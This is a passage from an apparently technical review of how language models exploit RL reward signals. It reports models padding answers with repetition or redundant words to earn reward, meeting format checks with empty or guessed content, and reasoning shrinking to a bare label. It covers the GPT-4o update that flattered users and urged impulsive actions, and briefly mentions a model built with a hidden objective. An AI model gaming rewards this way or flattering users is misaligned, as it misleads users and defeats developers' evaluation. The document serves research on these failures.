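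The preference data favoured length only mildly, but the reward models favoured it strongly. Singhal and colleagues found that the models learned very little from most pairs and gave both answers nearly the same score. In most of the pairs that the models did separate clearly, the longer answer was the preferred one. When a model gave the less preferred answer a much higher score, that answer was usually the longer one. Reward models, like the policies in earlier sections, seem to learn the easiest pattern first.

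Balancing the data, so that longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often, had mixed results. On WebGPT it removed the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD a correlation of 0.62 remained. On Stack the correlation disappeared and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, yet a panel of simulated judges preferred the answers of the policy trained with this reward model to those of the ordinary PPO model 57% of the time. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training.

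### Giving length its own output

*ODIN* (2024) tries to separate length from quality inside the reward model. The model has two heads, which are final layers that compute different scores from the same internal features. The sum of the quality score r_Q and the length score r_L has to predict which answer people preferred. Training also minimizes

|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

where L is the answer's length and ρ is a correlation. This pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards 0 and the length score's towards 1. Another term discourages the two heads from relying on the same features. The researchers then discard the length head and use only r_Q to train the policy.

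*ODIN* tested its method on conversations in which human raters had preferred the longer answer 66% of the time. An ordinary reward model identified the preferred answer in 86.8% of pairs where it was the longer one, but only 39.3% of pairs where it was the shorter one. For *ODIN*'s quality head, the figures were 82.4% and 45.4%. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%.

The quality score had a correlation of only −0.03 with length, but it still agreed with people less often than chance when they had preferred the shorter answer. The published accuracies imply that it rated the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model, while people preferred the longer answer in 66%. The correlation was probably near zero despite this because the researchers measured it across answers to many prompts, which can hide a preference for the longer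 of two answers to the same prompt. That remaining preference would matter in GRPO, which compares only answers to the same prompt.

Even so, the partial correction helped. GPT-4 rated policies trained with the quality head higher than those trained with the ordinary reward model at every comparable length above 210 tokens. Eight students who compared responses of similar length also preferred those from the quality-head policies. An explicit length penalty on the ordinary reward model helped too, but less.

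### A more recent reward model

Larger reward models have not solved the problem. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model based on Qwen2.5-72B to score open-ended answers from −5 to 5. They used it with GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base, which had to write out its thinking before its answer. During training, the answers grew rapidly while the thinking stayed about the same length. The researchers had hoped for more reasoning, and attribute the result to the reward model's preference for long responses.

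This evidence is indirect because it comes from measurements of the policy's responses, not of how the reward model scores length. The comparison of training with and without a length penalty also includes only data on length, so it doesn't show how much of the additional text was useless.

The main remedy was to penalize the difference in length between the answer and the thinking. The penalty began when the answer was 512 tokens longer than the thinking and reached its maximum at 2,048. A second penalty applied to long answers regardless of the thinking. With both penalties in place, thinking and answers grew together, and the answers were shorter than before.

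However, a model can reduce the first penalty by padding its thinking. When Zeng and colleagues trained on open-ended tasks alone, the thinking and the answer both grew abruptly after about 50 steps despite the penalties, and the team stopped the run at around step 150. Both grew gradually when the training data also included mathematics and science questions with checkable answers. A penalty on a difference in length therefore doesn't reliably limit total length.

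### A length term hidden in the loss

Models trained only on correctness often write longer responses as training continues, which many researchers have taken as a sign of better reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced part of this growth to a division in GRPO's loss function. The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens in each response and then over the responses in the group. Leaving out clipping, the update for a group of G responses is

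(1/G) · Σᵢ (A_i / L_i) · Σₜ ∇ log π(token t of response i)

where A_i is the response's advantage and L_i is its length. The inner sum is the direction that makes the whole response more likely. Dividing by L_i therefore has the same effect as replacing the advantage A_i with A_i / L_i.

For a wrong answer, A_i is negative, so A_i / L_i gets closer to zero as the answer gets longer. Long wrong answers therefore receive a weaker penalty than short ones. Among right answers, short ones receive more encouragement.

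Suppose a group contains four right answers of 1,000 tokens, two wrong answers of 500 tokens and two wrong answers of 5,000 tokens. If rewards are normalised using the population standard deviation, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. The table shows the weight of each token in the update, first under the original GRPO loss and then under DAPO, a variant that divides by the total number of tokens in the group (here 15,000).

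| Response | Advantage | Weight per token, GRPO (millionths) | Weight per token, DAPO (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +125 | +67 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −1 | −250 | −67 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −1 | −25 | −67 |

Under GRPO, each token in a wrong answer gets ten times the penalty of a token in a wrong answer ten times as long. When the update makes short wrong answers less likely, some of their probability can move to long wrong answers. If correctness is the only reward, this happens only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. The net effect on average length depends on how much length varies among the right answers and among the wrong ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* describes the two extremes, in which training only on right answers favours shorter responses and training only on wrong answers favours longer ones.

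Nobody seems to have chosen this length term deliberately. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula omits it. They suspect it came from pretraining code. In pretraining, developers pack text into blocks of equal length, so dividing by length only rescales the loss by a constant. This isn't true in reinforcement learning, where responses vary in length.

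Dr. GRPO, the variant without division by the standard deviation, also divides by a constant instead of by each response's length. Liu and colleagues compared it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, with correctness as the only reward. Under both methods, responses lengthened as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO largely prevented this. On the test problems, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and had similar accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO changes both divisions at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from no longer dividing by response length.

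Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, kept the division by the standard deviation and changed only the treatment of length, comparing the GRPO and DAPO versions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no prior training in long reasoning, performed poorly when trained with the GRPO version, and its wrong answers were much longer than its right ones. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, the two versions performed similarly.

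They attribute the contrast to how much lengths vary among answers to the same problem. Early in training, the standard deviation of these lengths was 1.10 times the mean for the Qwen model, but only 0.45 times the mean for the DeepSeek model. When the answers to a problem have similar lengths, dividing by length gives them similar weights.

Nohara and colleagues also tried a method meant to shorten responses, which samples 16 responses and trains on only the eight shortest. Both models wrote longer responses than they did under DAPO. The researchers suggest that discarding long responses also discards the long wrong answers, so these are never penalized and the model doesn't learn to avoid them.

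### Padding that earns reward

Other designers reward length directly. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, wanted a model to think longer about problems it was likely to get wrong. Their reward pays more for short right answers than for long ones, but penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones. Between a value r₀ for an empty response and r_L for one at the maximum length, it follows half a cosine wave:

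R = r_L + ½(r₀ − r_L)(1 + cos(πL / L_max))

Right and wrong answers have their own values of r₀ and r_L, and a response that reaches the limit gets a separate penalty. If r₀ is −1 and r_L is 0 for wrong answers, a wrong answer at half the maximum length earns −0.5, and one at 90% earns −0.02. A model that can't solve a problem can therefore avoid nearly all of the penalty for a wrong answer by writing more and stopping just before the limit.

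When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward for correctness alone, its reasoning grew until it no longer fitted into the 16,000-token window, and accuracy collapsed. The cosine reward stabilized the length and improved results on several benchmarks, but with more training the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. The word "alternatively", which the researchers treated as a sign that the model was trying another approach, became less frequent.

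The pressure to write more was greatest when accuracy was low, because the rule for wrong answers then applied to more responses. Yeo and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing repeated word sequences where they occurred. This shortened the reasoning and improved benchmark performance, so at least some of the removed text had been padding. They trained with PPO, so such padding does not require group normalization.

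In a separate experiment, they also let the reward for right answers increase with length, and responses rapidly grew much longer. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that models exploited rewards intended to encourage longer reasoning. One of its designs rewards the number of reasoning actions in a solution, with an upper bound to limit the incentive for padding.

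A metric can encourage padding without measuring length at all. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a video, using any words it liked. The reward first mapped different forms of a word, synonyms and related emotions to common groups, then compared the predicted groups with the correct ones. If the prediction contains m groups, the correct list contains n, and k groups appear in both, the score for one grouping scheme is

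F1 = 2k / (m + n)

The reward averaged this score over five schemes. The model learned to produce long lists of redundant emotion words. Adding a synonym of a word already in the list does not lower the score, because it adds no new group. For example, adding "joyful" and "cheerful" to "happy" leaves k and m unchanged.

The metric penalizes wrong additions only lightly. Adding a group that has probability p of being correct changes the expected score from 2k/(m + n) to (2k + 2p)/(m + n + 1). The expected score rises whenever p is greater than k/(m + n), which is half the current F1. At a score of 0.68, about the model's average, that threshold is 34%, so the model can increase its expected reward by listing emotions that are probably wrong.

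A penalty that multiplied the reward by a smaller factor as the number of surplus words grew stopped the overlong lists. The score fell from 68.4 to between 67.6 and 68.1, depending on the penalty. Training on the same data without reinforcement learning gave 62.8, so the model kept most of its improvement after it stopped padding. The small decline may not mean the model lost ability, since the test used the same metric that had rewarded the long lists.

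### When longer answers are better

A rise in average length alone doesn't prove that a model is padding, because a complete explanation may need 200 tokens where an incomplete one stopped after 100. Singhal and colleagues and *ODIN* compare responses of equal length, which shows whether training improved anything other than length, but not whether the additional text was worth reading. The 2% figure for WebGPT therefore doesn't mean that the other 98% of the reward gain was worthless.

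Singhal and colleagues trained a model with a reward that depended only on how close a response was to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred its answers to the untrained model's in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for answers trained with the learned reward model. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. To test whether the judges simply preferred longer answers, the researchers sampled eight answers per prompt from the untrained model and kept the longest. These were longer than the answers from the model trained for length, but won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD.

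Training for length had therefore improved the content too. The penalty for drifting from the original model was probably important, because without it responses grew longer still and their win rates fell to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, which was unlikely under the original model, leaving the trained model to reach the target length with more descriptive answers.

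In mathematics, we can test more directly whether length is useful by checking whether answers are correct. Nohara and colleagues trained models with length penalties of different strengths and compared their accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B-Base became more accurate as its average response length increased, so shortening its responses removed useful reasoning. The DeepSeek model was most accurate at an intermediate length, and training without a length penalty made its responses longer than that.

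To find out why, they sampled each problem many times and found the most common answer. In the models that wrote the longest responses, this answer was right at least as often as in the most accurate models, but individual responses agreed with it less often. A majority vote over many samples would therefore lose no accuracy, so the longest reasoning was more than padding. But a user who asks for only one response would be more likely to get a wrong answer.

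## Format rewards earned without solving the task

A format reward checks the layout of a response, so a wrong answer can earn it. Degenerate format compliance means meeting the required format with content that is empty, guessed or wrong. The harm from a format reward depends mostly on which responses already have the right layout and on whether another reward checks their content.

### What a format reward checks

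*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) lists a typical set of checks. On GSM8K, a correct answer earns 2.0. A response earns another 0.5 for having all the required tags and sections, 0.5 for the expected structure and 0.5 for containing a numeric answer, plus 0.1 each if its reasoning block and answer block are not empty. A wrong number in the right layout therefore earns 1.7 out of 3.7. For coding problems, passing the tests earns 1.0, but a program that fails them can earn 2.1 by parsing without errors, having the right layout and not looking trivial. These totals are large even though no single format check is worth more than a quarter of the reward for a correct GSM8K answer or half the reward for working code.

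Agents that act over many steps can also earn format rewards. *MemHarness* (2026), which trains agents to retrieve and use memories, gives a reward of 10 for completing a task and at most 0.1 for format. The format score requires one valid reasoning block and one valid action block at every step, one to five memory retrievals per episode, and output only in English. According to the paper, the bonus encourages this protocol without overshadowing the main objective. This holds unless all attempts in a group succeed or all fail, in which case group normalization magnifies the bonus.

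Models usually learn a format before they learn to solve more problems. A format takes only a few tokens, which are the same for every prompt, so rewarding one compliant response makes compliance more likely on all the other prompts. Rewarding a correct solution to one problem helps much less with the next. Exceptions include the small Qwen models mentioned earlier, which were slow to learn an unfamiliar format for tool calls.

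### Format as a substitute for correctness

Rewarding format alone can improve accuracy almost as much as rewarding correct answers. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 17,000 mathematics problems. One run gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and another gave 1 for any valid mathematical content inside `\boxed{}`, the command that marks a final answer, even if the answer was wrong. An empty box or a malformed expression such as `x +* 2` earned nothing.

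The two runs improved together for about 15 steps, which accounted for over 85% of the total gain. The format-only run then levelled off and had barely improved further after 100 steps. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks for this model and five others. The last column, calculated from the published scores, is the gain from the format reward divided by the gain from the correctness reward.

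| Model | Before training | Correctness only | Format only | Format gain as a share of correctness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 77% |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 44% |

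All six models improved without any feedback on whether their answers were right. The gain does not seem to come from test problems leaking into Qwen's training data. On three benchmarks chosen to avoid such leaks, the 7B model's average score rose from 5.2 to 14.6 with the format reward and to 16.3 with the correctness reward.

Much of the improvement probably came from the grading program being able to read more of the answers. In a separate test on MATH-500, 87.3% of the untrained 7B model's responses were correctly formatted and 61.7% were correct. After format-only training, the figures were 96.3% and 70.1%. If only correctly formatted responses can count as correct, about 71% of them were right before training. At that rate, the improvement in formatting alone would have raised accuracy to 68%, about three quarters of the total gain. Training on correctness produced slightly fewer correctly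 formatted responses, 95.0%, but 78% of them were right.

Ending its answers more cleanly also helped the model. Early in training it often repeated itself, for instance by writing one answer box after another, but this mostly stopped within 15 steps. The model does not seem to have learned new mathematics. When Xin and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem, at least one was right for 94.0% of problems both before and after format-only training.

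The plateau follows from how GRPO works. If 96.3% of responses comply, and compliance is equally likely on every problem, about 74% of groups of eight contain only compliant responses and produce no update. The remaining groups still train the model to avoid malformed answers, but the reward does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Xin and colleagues then added a length reward that peaked at half the maximum length and was positive only for correctly formatted responses. With this reward, the 7B model averaged 56.8, compared with 53.0 with the correctness reward. More than half of that difference comes from solving two more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, so it is weak evidence that format and length rewards work better than a correctness reward. The evidence that they can perform nearly as well is much stronger. Xin and colleagues expect this to work only if the model is already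 strong in the subject.

### When format-only training destroys accuracy

A small open experiment from 2026 trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K problems and rewarded the model only for putting its final answer inside a pair of answer tags. The share of responses in the right format rose from 0.438 to 0.968 by step 20 and to 1.000 by step 60. Accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.060 by step 20 and was 0.025 at the end. This was a single run with a small test set, but the fall is too large and steady to be sampling noise.

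Longer training cannot explain the difference. The small model learned from 800 responses in its whole run, fewer than the 1,024 that Xin and colleagues used in each step. It lost most of its accuracy while it was still learning the format. Its small batches may have made the updates erratic, though, which could have contributed to the loss of accuracy.

The small model had less to gain from better formatting because the experiment took the last number in a response as its answer, with or without tags. Better formatting therefore could not make more correct answers readable, which was the main source of improvement in the larger models. This does not explain the loss of 20 percentage points. The extraction rule could have misread some of the trained model's answers, although it agreed well with a judge model on a sample of 500 responses.

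The starting model probably matters most, and more than its initial accuracy suggests. DeepSeek-Math-7B scored almost zero before training and still improved, presumably because it could solve problems but did not present the answers properly. A format reward makes compliant responses more common, along with any other traits they share. It therefore also reinforces complete solutions if the model tends to use the format when it has completed a solution, but reinforces guessing if the model uses the format just as often when it guesses.

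The 0.5B model seems closer to the second case. In the sample of 500 responses, only 31% of the correct responses had the answer inside the tags, while the untrained model used the format in about 40% of all its responses. These figures come from different samples, but they suggest that tagged responses were, if anything, less accurate than untagged ones. If so, the format reward favoured wrong responses from the first training step.

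In both experiments the format reward was the only reward, so neither shows the effect of adding a minor format reward to a primary one. Another run with the 0.5B model combined the two, with a weight of 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on format. Format compliance rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy to 0.335, practically the same, but compliance fell to 0.062. Here the format reward preserved a useful layout with almost no loss of accuracy. The correctness reward was enough to prevent the collapse, even though it was lenient and gave credit for the right number anywhere in the response.

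### Models that drop the reasoning block

Many format rewards require a reasoning block followed by an answer block. In *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the reasoning block becomes optional. They trained six models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Ministral and Yi families, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, on mathematics, code and logic. The training algorithms were DAPO, REINFORCE++ and a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

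A correct answer earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 5. A valid format earned another 3 points and an invalid one lost 4. Format therefore counted for almost as much as correctness, with a gap of 7 points between valid and invalid formats and 8 between right and wrong answers. A strict version of the format, used for comparison, accepted only reasoning followed by an answer. The flexible version also accepted several alternating blocks, or an answer block alone.

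Sanyal and colleagues expected the models to use longer reasoning blocks on hard problems and skip them on easy ones. Instead, in every run with the flexible reward, the models ended up writing only an answer block. They were less accurate than models trained with the strict reward in 21 of 24 comparisons.

| Task | Average accuracy, strict format | Average accuracy, flexible format |
|---|---|---|
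| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| rStar-Coder (programming) | 68.6% | 65.8% |
| ReClor (logical reading) | 77.8% | 73.1% |
| Planning-Mystery (sequential planning) | 73.3% | 70.3% |

These losses of three to five points are small for models that have supposedly stopped reasoning. The published examples suggest that some models still reasoned, but did so in the answer block instead of the separate reasoning block. When asked for the speeds of a ship and a river, Qwen left out the reasoning block but began its answer block by naming the unknown speeds. In a geometry problem, it also started working through the solution inside the answer tags. In a third example, about four boys sharing the cost of a boat, it gave only a number, 10, when the right answer was 13.

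An answer earned the same format reward with or without the reasoning block, so the models lost none of that reward by dropping the block. An answer block alone also has fewer tags to get wrong. The prompts may have contributed too, since the strict one told the model to reason first, whereas the flexible one said it could choose to think if it was not comfortable answering. Because the prompt and the reward changed together, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

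A penalty for drifting from the original model limited the change. With a penalty coefficient of 0.3, the model stayed closer to its original format and its reward stayed low, while with a coefficient of 0.1 it learned the short format. In one long run, responses suddenly became much shorter around step 600, and reward rose.

### What the reward-decomposition experiments isolate

Sanyal and colleagues also split the format reward into three parts to test whether models learn the simplest part first. The easy format required a boxed answer anywhere in the response. The medium format required the boxed answer to be inside an answer block, and the full format also required a reasoning block before that answer block. Each format included the requirements of the simpler ones, so a response in the full format earned all three rewards.

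When all three formats earned the same reward, the easy format's reward came close to its maximum within 200 to 300 steps, followed by the medium format's and then the full format's. Part of this order is built into the design, because every response in the full format also satisfies the easy one, so the easy format can never be less common. The delay between the curves is more informative, because it shows that the models did not jump straight to the full format, which earned all three rewards.

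In another experiment, the rewards for the easy, medium and full formats were 1, 2 and 4. The paper's abstract says the answer-only collapse persisted even when the fuller format had up to four times the reward. The detailed results, however, show that the higher reward did change what the models learned, after a delay. The models learned the easy format first and made little progress on the others for 150 to 200 steps, after which the medium and full formats improved together.

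The incentive to meet the full format was also only 1.6 times as strong as the incentive to meet the easy one, although its reward was four times as large. A response that met none of the formats received −4, so meeting the easy requirement raised the format reward by 5, from −4 to 1, and meeting the full requirement raised it by 8, from −4 to 4.

The third experiment gave equal rewards for three mutually exclusive formats: a boxed answer at the end, a single answer block, or a reasoning block followed by an answer block. Every run converged on the boxed ending, even though the prompt asked for the reasoning and answer blocks. The rewards for the other two formats stayed at their initial low values.

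This design rules out the explanations that the easy format earned more reward or that the models had to learn it before they could learn the others. The remaining explanation is how easily the models produced each format at the start, which fits the earlier account of why training favours easier rewards. The experiment does not show that the models would give up reward for an easier format, because all three formats earned the same reward. It also does not show that they prefer less reasoning, because the format they settled on allowed any amount of working before the box.

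### Reasoning that shrinks to a label

In other cases, the reasoning disappears. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would score better on a benchmark. The model received a reward of 3 for a correct prediction and −3 for a wrong one. It also gained 0.5 for including a reasoning block and 0.5 for labelling its answer, and lost 0.5 for each of these it omitted.

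Near step 24,000, responses suddenly became much longer and the reward dropped sharply. Their length then fell to nine tokens, just enough to pass the format checks and give a prediction, and stayed there while the reward recovered to its previous level. This is a clear case of degenerate format compliance, because the format reward was meant to encourage reasoning but did not check whether the responses contained any.

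A response with real reasoning in the same layout would have earned the same format reward, so the reward probably did not cause the shortening, though it also did not prevent it. Reasoning may also have done little to improve the predictions. The model trained with this method scored 72.7%, compared with 71.4% for a version that kept coherent reasoning and 77.1% for a copy trained on labelled examples to answer without any reasoning. The shortening mainly hurt people who wanted to know why the model preferred one idea.

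Mule and colleagues then penalized responses under 600 characters and strengthened the penalty for drifting from the original model. The model, which had met the format requirement with an empty block, now met the length requirement by repeating three or four sentences before giving its prediction.

Training first on a small set of written explanations worked better. The model then kept coherent reasoning through reinforcement learning with DAPO, but with Dr. GRPO its explanations became shorter and often superficial. For example, it preferred an idea for being "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates. Accuracy did not reveal this difference, because both versions scored 71.4%.

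Reasoning can disappear without any auxiliary reward. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether online content broke a policy. When the models were rewarded only for the correct label, their explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and many became almost empty statements followed by "true" or "false". The measured rate of factual errors also fell, largely because shorter explanations contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

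*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar collapse, in which ordinary GRPO with an outcome reward reduced responses to nearly zero length by the end of training. In the earlier experiments, the Qwen models still wrote solutions of around 300 tokens after correctness-only training on hard mathematics. The difference is probably due to how much the written reasoning helps. A moderation model can often guess correctly between two labels, but a model that guesses the answer to a competition problem is usually wrong. When explanations do little to improve the label, rewarding the label does little to preserve them.

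In the moderation study, auxiliary rewards were part of the remedy. Liu and colleagues compared three combinations of rewards, weighting the rewards in each equally. One added a reward for staying within a target length, and another also used a judge to score the reasoning against a rubric based on the moderation policy. The table gives F1 scores, which here account for both missed violations and false alarms.

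| Rewards | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Also target length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Also target length and reasoning rubric | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The target length did not improve Qwen3-8B's score, while adding the rubric improved both models' scores. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the pattern fits the forecasting experiment, where a minimum length brought back text but not reasoning. The rubric checked whether the model had applied the policy correctly, which layout and word count cannot show.

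## Style rewards that spread beyond their intended setting

A style reward that applies in only one setting, such as an optional personality, can still change how the model writes elsewhere. This is more surprising than the broad effects of the length and format rewards in earlier sections, which applied to every response in training. Sometimes the developers did not choose the style at all, because a reward model or judge gives higher scores to certain words or layouts.

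### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that lasted through several releases of ChatGPT. In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, the company investigated complaints that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher had noticed goblins and gremlins in its metaphors and asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming at the time.

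The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. This personality, called Nerdy, came with an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

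The instruction explained some of the playfulness, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit from one model to the next. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

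The audit does not prove that the reward favoured the words themselves. Responses that mentioned goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to encourage playfulness. The effect on training would be much the same, since the update also reinforces words that tend to accompany the rewarded style.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

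OpenAI applied this reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. But as creature words became more common in those responses during training, they increased by nearly the same relative proportion in responses written without the prompt.

Two rates can grow by the same factor and still differ greatly in absolute terms. If the share of responses mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 4% with the Nerdy personality and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it, both rates would have quadrupled, but most users would never see a goblin. However, ChatGPT wrote 39 times as many responses without the Nerdy personality as with it, so even a low rate in those responses produced a third of all goblin mentions.

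A general change in the model's vocabulary would produce this pattern. A language model gives each candidate token a score *z* and a probability proportional to e^z. If training raises a rare word's score by δ in every context, the word becomes about e^δ times as likely in each, regardless of how common it was there before. If training had tied the change to the Nerdy prompt, the word would have become more likely only under that prompt.

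Growth was less even in the released models. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* cites an OpenAI chart in which goblin mentions grew between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly. The habit may have transferred more readily to styles that resembled Nerdy, although other differences between the two models could also have contributed.

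OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never offered it, yet used these words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI explains this with a feedback loop that includes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses.

| Step in OpenAI's account | Evidence it published |
|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favours a playful style | OpenAI designed it for this purpose |
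| Some highly rewarded responses contain creature words | Such responses scored higher in 76.2% of audited datasets |
| The model uses the words more often in its training samples | Mentions rose both with and without the Nerdy prompt |
| Developers reuse model-written samples for supervised fine-tuning | GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" |
| Fine-tuning makes the words still more likely | GPT-5.5 used them more often than GPT-5.4 |

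The measurements support the first three steps well, but the last two are mostly inference. OpenAI did not publish how many of the fine-tuning examples contained creature words, how many of those came from earlier models, or how much they changed GPT-5.5. The company had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the Nerdy reward itself may still have influenced that model. Training two copies that differed only in whether their fine-tuning data included the creature examples would separate these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test.

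OpenAI calls the Nerdy reward one of "many small incentives" but does not disclose its weight. This reward for one personality probably changed the model's vocabulary in general, but the case does not show how small a weight is enough to do so.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. The search also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were verbal habits, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the model was never to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

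People outside the company noticed the habit without knowing its cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collects early guesses, including that human raters must have liked goblins. Its author spent about an hour asking GPT models simple questions and could not get them to mention goblins. But Arena, a site where people compare models, found a rise in goblin mentions in its own traffic, and the piece quotes Arena as saying it had not told the models to avoid mentioning creatures. A habit can be obvious across many conversations and still not appear in a short test.

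### Experiments on habits that cross settings

Other research makes OpenAI's account more plausible. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) studied models that can answer with or without a separate thinking phase. When researchers trained them to answer without it, the style of the thinking phase leaked into their answers. Supervised fine-tuning on texts from other sources transferred the style within the first few steps, while GRPO did so gradually, apparently because the samples with such reasoning were the ones that earned rewards. In models whose own thinking style matched the fine-tuning texts, fine-tuning caused about twice as much drift as GRPO. This suggests that reusing a model's own outputs as training examples could spread a habit efficiently, although the fine-tuning texts contained whole chains of reasoning rather than an occasional odd word.

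*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports an attempt to confine a behaviour to one setting. The researchers fine-tuned a model on risky advice under system prompts that contained an invented "quarantine" token, hoping that it would give such advice only when the token was present. The model often still gave misaligned answers when English synonyms replaced the token, though how often varied widely between training runs.

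The effects of a reward can also spread to behaviours that training never rewarded. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a model deliberately built to do whatever it expects reward models to rate highly. The model also acted on supposed preferences of reward models that its training had not reinforced. Nothing suggests that such an objective caused ChatGPT's goblins.

### User ratings and flattery in GPT-4o

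A year before the goblin investigation, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of a more serious change in style. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. The company believed that together these changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable responses, so they probably amplified the problem. OpenAI called this an early assessment.

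Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but rewards that each have a small effect can have a large effect together. Suppose that the primary reward has a standard deviation of 1 and a developer adds an unrelated reward with a standard deviation of 0.5. By the correlation formula in the section on group normalization, the primary reward's correlation with the advantage falls from 1 to 0.89. With four such rewards, also unrelated to each other, it falls to 0.71. If all four favour exactly the same agreeable responses, it falls to 0.45, although the primary reward's weight has not changed. Tests of one reward at a time would show only the decline to 0.89.

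This is only an illustration, because we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the reward based on user ratings. OpenAI did not disclose the reward formula, the weights or what its primary reward measured, and it did not publish a test of the update with and without the ratings. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A rating records whether a user liked one response, which may be a poor measure of whether the advice served them well a month later.

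OpenAI's standard evaluations before release found no major problem, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch. Testing whether users like a model is a poor check on a reward based on user approval, because if users prefer flattery, a flattering model will do well on both.

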